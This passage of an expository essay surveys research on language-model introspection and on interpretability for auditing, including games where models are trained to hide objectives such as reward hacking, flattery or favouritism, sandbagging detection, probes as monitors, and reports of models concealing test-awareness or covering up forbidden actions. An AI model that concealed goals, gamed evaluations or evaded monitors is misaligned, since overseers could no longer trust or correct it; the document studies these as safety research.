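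v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

During a different conversation, Lindsey added a multiple of v to the activations h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

If a(bread) is (5, 2, 1) and the average is (3, 2, 2), then v is (2, 0, −1). At strength α = 2, the injection adds (4, 0, −2) at each token from the start of the trial onwards.

Researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts and do so in some trials, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The text of this conversation never mentions bread. To succeed, the model has to answer coherently, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model pushed towards bread will soon start writing about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own words.

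Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models mostly did worse. None of the commercial Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one odd failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

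Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes by using the same patterns with unrelated questions to which the answer is no. They did not produce more yeses. He also tested whether the model was claiming to detect a thought as an excuse to mention the word, by telling it that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns had to be about four times as strong to produce any reports, and at that strength only 9 of 100 produced one.

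In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked only whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier computations, as well as the text, to judge whether it meant the word.

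Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and does not come from the model reading its own output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, so an urge to say "bread" is not enough. Lindsey has only indirect evidence of such a representation, and much of the later dispute is about whether it exists.

### An alarm without a name

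In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

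Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". If it could detect something of what the researchers had injected, its mistakes should have been related to the right answer. Instead they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. With no injection, Qwen outputs "apple" with a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word". Even the correct names may owe little to introspection, since a model pushed towards bread is likely to output "bread" when it has to name something. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it named the concept far less often.

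Lederman and Mahowald's controls were also stricter than Lindsey's. Like him, they found little sign that injections make a model answer yes to plain questions, but wrong yes answers were more common when the questions were worded more like the original. At one of the better settings, 29% of Qwen's coherent answers were yes when it was asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% were yes when it was asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Reports about itself were still more common at the layers the researchers went on to use, so they conclude that the model does detect something unusual, without identifying what it is.

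*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this could work in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Features that the paper calls gates promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing unusual is happening. An injection activates many other features that each suppress the gates slightly. If they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "yes".

To test this, the researchers set the leading gates back to their normal values during injections, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, and the model then reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept relied mostly on different features in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming are separate.

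Gemma does not learn to detect injections by predicting text. Before any further training, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another open model, which has checkpoints from each stage of training, gained the ability when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. That training may also hide the ability, since models learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction behind Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

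The wording of the prompt also has a large effect on the results, so a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the model. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Qwen-32B accurate information about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, according to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Giving Llama-70B a similar document lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

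Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that in Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without intervening on its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these as injections. When the models were given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama still mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to report no intervention at all.

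This is strong evidence that the models do not know that somebody has altered their activations, but weaker evidence that they know nothing about their own state. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor what it is thinking about without being able to tell where the thought came from. Similarly, if an electrode made you think of bread, you might not know that the electrode was the cause.

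Their deeper objection is that no success rate could show that a model introspects. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could catch many injections, but nobody would call it introspective. Researchers therefore have to look at how the model produces the report. The gates are a first step, but features that normally produce a "no" and switch off when disturbed may be no more than a good anomaly detector.

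### Scores computed from activations

In neurofeedback, people learn to change a signal from their own brain. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this for language models, using sentences in which somebody describes doing something decent or wrong. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens and computed a score along a chosen direction, as a probe does. They labelled high-scoring sentences 1 and low-scoring sentences 0. The model's prompt contained up to 256 labelled sentences but no explanation of the labels. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would get a given label, or shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence the researchers had chosen.

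The chosen direction was sometimes that of a probe for morality and sometimes a principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary, ranked from most variation to least. Models learned to report the morality direction fastest and best. They did fairly well on the top-ranked components and worse on those ranked much lower.

To measure control, the researchers compared the average scores when the model aimed for 1 and for 0, then divided the difference by the typical spread:

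d = (m₁ − m₀) / spread

If d is 1 and the scores follow bell curves, the average score when the model aims for 1 is higher than about 84% of the scores when it aims for 0. The morality direction was again the easiest to control, and the second component was much easier than the 512th. When the model could not choose its own words, the effects were much smaller, and in early layers they were close to zero.

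Control was also imprecise. Labels based on a leading component were usually less effective at moving the activations along that component than labels based on other directions. Li and colleagues conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their activation space. They worry that a model could use this control to evade a probe that monitors it for harmful thoughts.

But the model may not have used its activations to find the answer. If the sentences labelled 1 all describe kindness, the model can learn the rule from the text alone, as a person could. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was still a property of the activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For the leading principal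 components, a simple classifier given only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model.

The same criticism applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), in which models reported how strongly they held conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might know that the capital of France is Paris while its prompt says Rome. The reports shifted when the researchers injected activations for the false claim without changing the text. This shows that the activations affect the report, but they affect everything a model writes. Singh and colleagues could predict one of the belief labels for Llama-3-70B 50% of the time using only the words in the position of "France" and "Rome", while the model's own reports matched the label 46% of the time. Injecting activations could also change the reports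 of a model that was guessing from those words.

Later experiments tried to close this loophole. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that earlier successes could have come from superficial strategies. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) has a different model write some of the sentences, so the model under study cannot raise its score by using its own activations to choose the words. It could still raise its score by changing how it processes the sentences, but the score could also rise because the other model learned from the conversation which sentences score well. The researchers need another experiment to tell these apart. They report limited control, a much more modest result than the original.

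### Training a model to explain itself

Researchers can also train models to give better reports, and Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (2024) sets out a programme for doing so. (The essay's date must be wrong, since it cites work from late 2025.) Suppose a model diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it, and not because of the symptoms. When asked why, the model should say that it followed the user's suggestion. If further training makes it ignore such suggestions, its explanation should change too. Li also requires privileged access, which means the model should explain itself better than another model could with the same information and resources.

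*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, whose lead author is Belinda Li, puts this into practice by using interventions to produce the right answers. In one task, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, and to what. They then train a second model, the explainer, to predict the result, and test it on interventions it has not seen.

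When the target was Qwen3-8B, an explainer made from another copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for an explainer made from Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for Qwen without the training. The gap between the Qwen and Llama explainers was wider when they predicted whether removing a hint such as "Hint: A" would change Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. The trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama and 8.9% for untrained Qwen.

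These results are much better than those from asking a model to explain itself without training, and they suggest that being similar to the target helps. It is less clear whether being the same model helps. On a task of describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer made from that model scored 76.2 out of 100, while one made from its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0 and one made from Qwen scored 70.3. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, as closely related models do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar finding by Song and colleagues that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which sets how randomly they choose words, than that of other models.

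Training a model to explain itself could also change how it works, making its explanations out of date. This problem didn't arise in the study because the target stayed fixed while its copy learned to explain it. Belinda Li also warns that many questions are too easy. For example, a model could guess without introspection that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of".

### One model reading another

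In other recent methods, a model reads activations much as it would read words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a model to answer questions about activations from the original. The copy receives a prompt with some placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector v from the original model to the copy's own activations h, after scaling it to the same length:

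h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples. It answers questions about instructions the original model had received, classifies texts, and predicts the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

An oracle might simply reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as any reader would. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people and took activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. They asked an oracle, which had never seen the biographies, for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Oracles can therefore recover some facts that are absent from the text, but most of their answers were wrong, and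 they often answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training but finds that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they may be reconstructing the text.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations without needing a question. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) attributes them to work by Fraser-Taliente and others from the same year. One model turns an activation h into a short English description, and another turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual score is the fraction of the variation in the original activations that the reconstructions capture. If three activations were the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and their reconstructions were 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors would add up to 2. The squared distances of the original numbers from their average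 add up to 8, so the score would be 1 − 2/8, or 75%.

A good score shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that what it says is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training does not require a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation. A description could say that a model plans to refuse a request when it is only reading about refusals, and the activation could still be reconstructed from it almost accurately. The two models could also come to use a word in a way people don't, as Gemma did with "lack". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the descriptions identify activations without explaining them.

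*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks the descriptions against known facts, using English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers ask Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language, giving it either the essay or descriptions of a few activations. If it does better with the descriptions, they reveal something that the model picked up but did not state. A stricter test would be an intervention, in which researchers change one claim in a description, turn the new description into an activation, put that back into the original model, and see whether its behaviour changes as the new claim predicts.

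### Using reports as labels

You could find the neurons for carrying because you reported both when something happened and what it was. Language models that haven't been trained to report on their activations are much less reliable. Their reports of injected thoughts may show that something unusual happened during a run, but they often misidentify it. A researcher who relied on Qwen's answers would wrongly label much of the record "apple".

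The reports may not work even as an alarm outside the laboratory. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 contain something unusual. A model with a 20% success rate would detect two of them. Lindsey's experiments found no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. That rate would produce about 30 false alarms in the other 990 runs. The experiments also used strong, artificial disturbances that would never occur in normal use.

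Training could help, much as Churchland's trainee could learn to report a dopamine level by comparing guesses with an instrument. Networks suit this training because researchers can inject a concept, ask for a report and correct it as often as they like. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models this way until they detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training, with no false alarms. Whether philosophers call this introspection would matter little for labelling a record, so long as the reports were also accurate about thoughts that nobody had injected. That accuracy is harder to test, because researchers would need to know what those thoughts were.

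Trained reports also depend on the labels people already have. The explainer for Llama's features learned from existing descriptions, and it reached most of its final score with only 0.8% of them, so it could save researchers a lot of work. But it may repeat mistakes in those descriptions, whereas your report of carrying a 1 is evidence independent of the scanner. The explainer would also have trouble with a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop move, because nobody could have written a good description to train it on.

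## Finding a hidden objective inside a language model

If interpretability deserves priority as safety work, it should help people find flaws that don't show in a model's behaviour. Researchers test this with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a flaw and hide it, and a second group, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it. The first group knows the flaw, so it can check the second group's answer, much as Jonas and Kording could judge their methods because they knew how the 6502 works.

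### Four teams look for one objective

In the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective that involved reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said that only some of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder, and that one of these won by a wide margin. That team's only member in New York finished before the members on the Pacific coast had started work. New York is three hours ahead, so the search probably took a morning at most.

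It is hard to say how much of this success came from access to activations. A team that could search the training data might find a document that hinted at the objective and guess the rest without reading any activations. A sparse autoencoder could help a team find the same document sooner, by showing that a related feature was active during an unrelated conversation, but the document would still provide much of the evidence.

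Skill also affects the results. According to Nanda, the participants on the Pacific coast, who got up later, formed a separate team and did less well than their colleague in New York. With only four teams, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the tools and how much from the people using them.

Human teams also cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents, which can investigate the same model repeatedly with different tools.

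In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) helped separate the two sorts of access by letting agents of this kind read short English descriptions of a misaligned model's activations. These agents did better than agents without the descriptions, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Activations can therefore sometimes be enough, at least for some models.

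The same tool helped audit a real product, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. The tool's descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods. Someone reading only the model's answers would miss this belief. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so its answers during the test are a less reliable guide to its normal behaviour.

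### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing tools on a single hidden objective shows little about which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

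The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into the models. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. Many models then admitted what they did when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. The weaker form of this training used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger form also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two training methods and two forms of concealment training produced 56 models.

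The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with its target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Behaviour found |
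|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a forced opening, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools rely on the text the target writes, not on its internal workings. The first gives the target text without the usual conversation format and lets it continue. The second has the target write what a user might say next, and the third forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. In each case, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and collected the results. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the investigator seldom used them well. The investigator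 never asked the target to continue a text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

The inside tools were much less useful. The five tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of intervention that push the activations in a chosen direction. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training in concealment, the investigator did three or four percentage points worse with the tools.

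Pushing activations towards honesty was harmful because the target often confessed to faults it did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. A person who trusted the intervention's name would have made the same mistake, since a direction that separates honest answers from deceptive ones in a pair of examples does not necessarily make a model tell the truth.

### What the outside tools recovered

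Part of the outside tools' success came from the training data. A model that has read 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's faults may write something similar when it continues a text. On these models, the best outside tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs, even after the stronger training in concealment. When the researchers had a target write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies and to find the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another. None of the inside tools helped to find that behaviour.

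The tools revealed much less about models that had learned from conversations. When these models had also received the stronger training in concealment, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool, whether it used inside or outside access, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. These models may be more realistic targets, since a real flaw would not usually come with thousands of documents describing it.

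The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the inside tools. The investigator could use the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle only on a fixed set of 50 general prompts. A loyalty that appears only in discussions of foreign policy might leave no trace in the activations for those prompts. With the outside tools, the investigator could give the helper a hint about what to try next. The investigator with an inside tool was closer to the observer in the koan, who can see the memory but cannot touch the keyboard. The sparse autoencoder also came from the original Llama, so it had no features specific to what the later training added.

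In other cases the investigator had the evidence but did not understand it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the right answer, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done more with the same clue, and current models are more capable than Haiku 4.5.

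The sparse autoencoder did help with a target that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it had features for AI governance and criticism of government to guide it. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two outside tools. An auditor would have had little reason to choose the sparse autoencoder unless these other tools were unavailable.

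Another reason for caution about all these numbers is that the investigator succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right. In a real audit, nobody would know which guess was right, so somebody would have to check them all.

Outside tools may not have an advantage against every kind of concealment. In another game from 2025, Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Outside methods were not enough, because a model that does badly on purpose can look just like a weak model. Simple methods of reading activations were also unreliable. More training restored the hidden abilities, but it also improved some models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so auditors could wrongly flag them.

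Developers can compare a model's activations before and after a round of training, which the investigator could not do. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent made this comparison and identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that used only prompts. The method works well partly because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely and harder to find.

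### Nanda's case for cheap and partial methods

Nanda has worked on some of the field's most complete explanations, but he no longer expects full access to give reliable knowledge of what a model is thinking. In 2025 he published an article titled "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI". On 80,000 Hours he said he meant it as a criticism of people's expectations. He thinks that no other method will find deception reliably either, and that asking for a guarantee is like asking for proof that a particular person will never betray you.

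One of his reasons is that researchers often lack a correct answer to check against. A model that says something false may be lying, mistaken, or following a rule of thumb without any view about the truth. To train a probe for lies, researchers first have to decide which of the model's false answers were lies. Auditing games avoid this problem because researchers plant the flaw themselves, but this also makes the games artificial.

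Another reason is that many small influences contribute to each answer. When a model outputs that Michael Jordan played basketball, it may be using a stored fact, but the word "Jordan" alone makes basketball more likely, and so does the fact that basketball is a common sport. A complete explanation would have to include all of these. Nanda compares this level of detail to knowing that someone is speaking 1% faster than usual because they slept half an hour less.

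He thinks incomplete methods are still worth having, and has become especially enthusiastic about probes. In one experiment, he and his colleagues gave a model harmful requests worded to get around its refusals. The model often complied, but its activations in earlier layers still showed that it had recognised the request as harmful. A probe could detect this even with kinds of wording it had not been trained on.

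Wiblin had read that the probe was right 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probe detects when a user wants something harmful, which is much easier than detecting when the model does. People had also had little opportunity to try to fool such probes in everyday use.

Even so, the low cost of a probe makes it useful. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a probe classifies 99.9% of each kind correctly. It will flag 999 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Half of the flags are false, but a slower and more expensive check now has to examine only about 2,000 requests instead of a million. Developers are unlikely to use an expensive method on every request. Nanda gives the example of a monitor that would double the budget needed to run Google's Gemini models.

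He also uses a version of the brain scanner analogy. If he were locked in a room and planning to escape, he says, he would find it much harder to evade a good brain scan than to evade somebody reading his notebook over his shoulder. The notebook stands for the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In 2025 he expected this written reasoning to remain valuable evidence for another one to three years. After that, models might be able to plan without writing anything, or might write in a form that people cannot follow.

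Nanda's whole team at Google DeepMind adopted this approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse engineer models to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. The post's motivating example is an intervention at Anthropic that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to treat its situation as a test. The researchers could use the intervention without fully understanding how Claude recognises tests.

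### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug by making a program print a few of its values, which may give the programmer a misleading picture of the program. With a debugger, the programmer can stop the program and inspect everything, and often sees at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding to help most when a model's behaviour fits two explanations, for instance when the model may only be pretending to cooperate.

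Gao's other argument is about future models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Gao likens relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings with relevant-sounding names until the problem goes away. An explanation of why the method works would either carry over to the next model or give some warning that it won't.

Gao also thinks the field is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trains new models with few connections to get these results, and has not yet shown that anyone could explain an existing model as simply. Gao admits that on the strictest measures researchers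 have devised, every current method scores exactly zero.

A commenter under the post doubts that the goal makes sense, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold in their head. Gao could answer that a person needs to understand only the part that bears on a particular question, and can look up the rest. The commenter argues that this is not enough for certainty, because someone would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. A weaker goal, such as having good reasons to trust an answer without proof, may be achievable, but it makes the ambitious programme look more like the pragmatic one.

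The objection is right that no one person could completely understand a network. It is a weaker objection to the work itself, as the commenter accepts, because even an unattainable goal can lead researchers to useful methods. No one understands every part of a modern aircraft either. Engineers manage because they designed its parts to interact in limited ways, and ambitious researchers are trying to find out whether a trained network can be divided up similarly.

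Some encouraging news on this came in November 2026. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises two posts in which the interpretability company Goodfire argued that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons also seemed to have one recognisable function, and automatically written descriptions could be used to predict when they would be active.

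testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on nonsense, on attempts to get around a model's refusals, or on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. These are the cases that matter most for safety, because the purpose of an audit is to discover what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. A small average error could also hide a large one on rare inputs. The post suggests a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

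### What to do when the alarm goes off

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that building superintelligent AI with current methods would be disastrous. They say that people in the industry, including a few heads of laboratories, have made a form of the scanner argument to them: an AI could not deceive its developers, because they have full access to its "brain" and would notice it thinking about deception. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

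Part of their answer is that nobody can read these thoughts well enough, and that the thoughts will become harder to follow as AI becomes more capable. They think using other AIs to read them would not help much, because a weak AI would probably understand no more than the human experts do, and one clever enough to understand would itself need watching.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that researchers build an alarm that sounds for some fraction of deceptive thoughts. They ask, "When the alarm goes off, will everyone just stop?" An alarm would not show developers how to make a model with the right goals. Engineers cannot remove only the part of a model that makes up facts, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect deception to be even harder to remove. Developers under pressure to release a product might therefore train the model until the alarm stopped.

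Amodei's comparison with MRI also includes further training after a bad scan, but training a network to produce better scan results can make the scans less trustworthy. A private brain scan doesn't have this problem because nobody uses the result to train the brain.

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is about what people would do with the evidence, so better evidence alone cannot answer it. After an alarm, a company could still delay a release, restrict what the model is allowed to do, or look for the cause, and a regulator could require any of these. An alarm that experts trusted might also make it easier to persuade people to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that reading an AI's thoughts would be helpful, but they deny that it would solve the problem and conclude that humanity should back off from building such systems.

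### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on the ambitious programme, including the work that traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It monitors models for misaligned thoughts they do not put into words, looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour, and continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

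This brings the team closer to Nanda's position, for somewhat different reasons. Nanda became less hopeful about complete explanations, while Lindsey puts more weight on how urgently developers need partial ones. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. People investigating such incidents often need to know what the model was thinking or what in its situation led it to act.

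The update also gives a reason to expect outside methods to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The success of outside tools on 56 versions of Llama is therefore a poor guide to how well they will work on newer models. Inside tools may not do better, since they helped least on the models that were best at concealment, but they will matter more if models write less and less of their reasoning in the notebook Nanda described.
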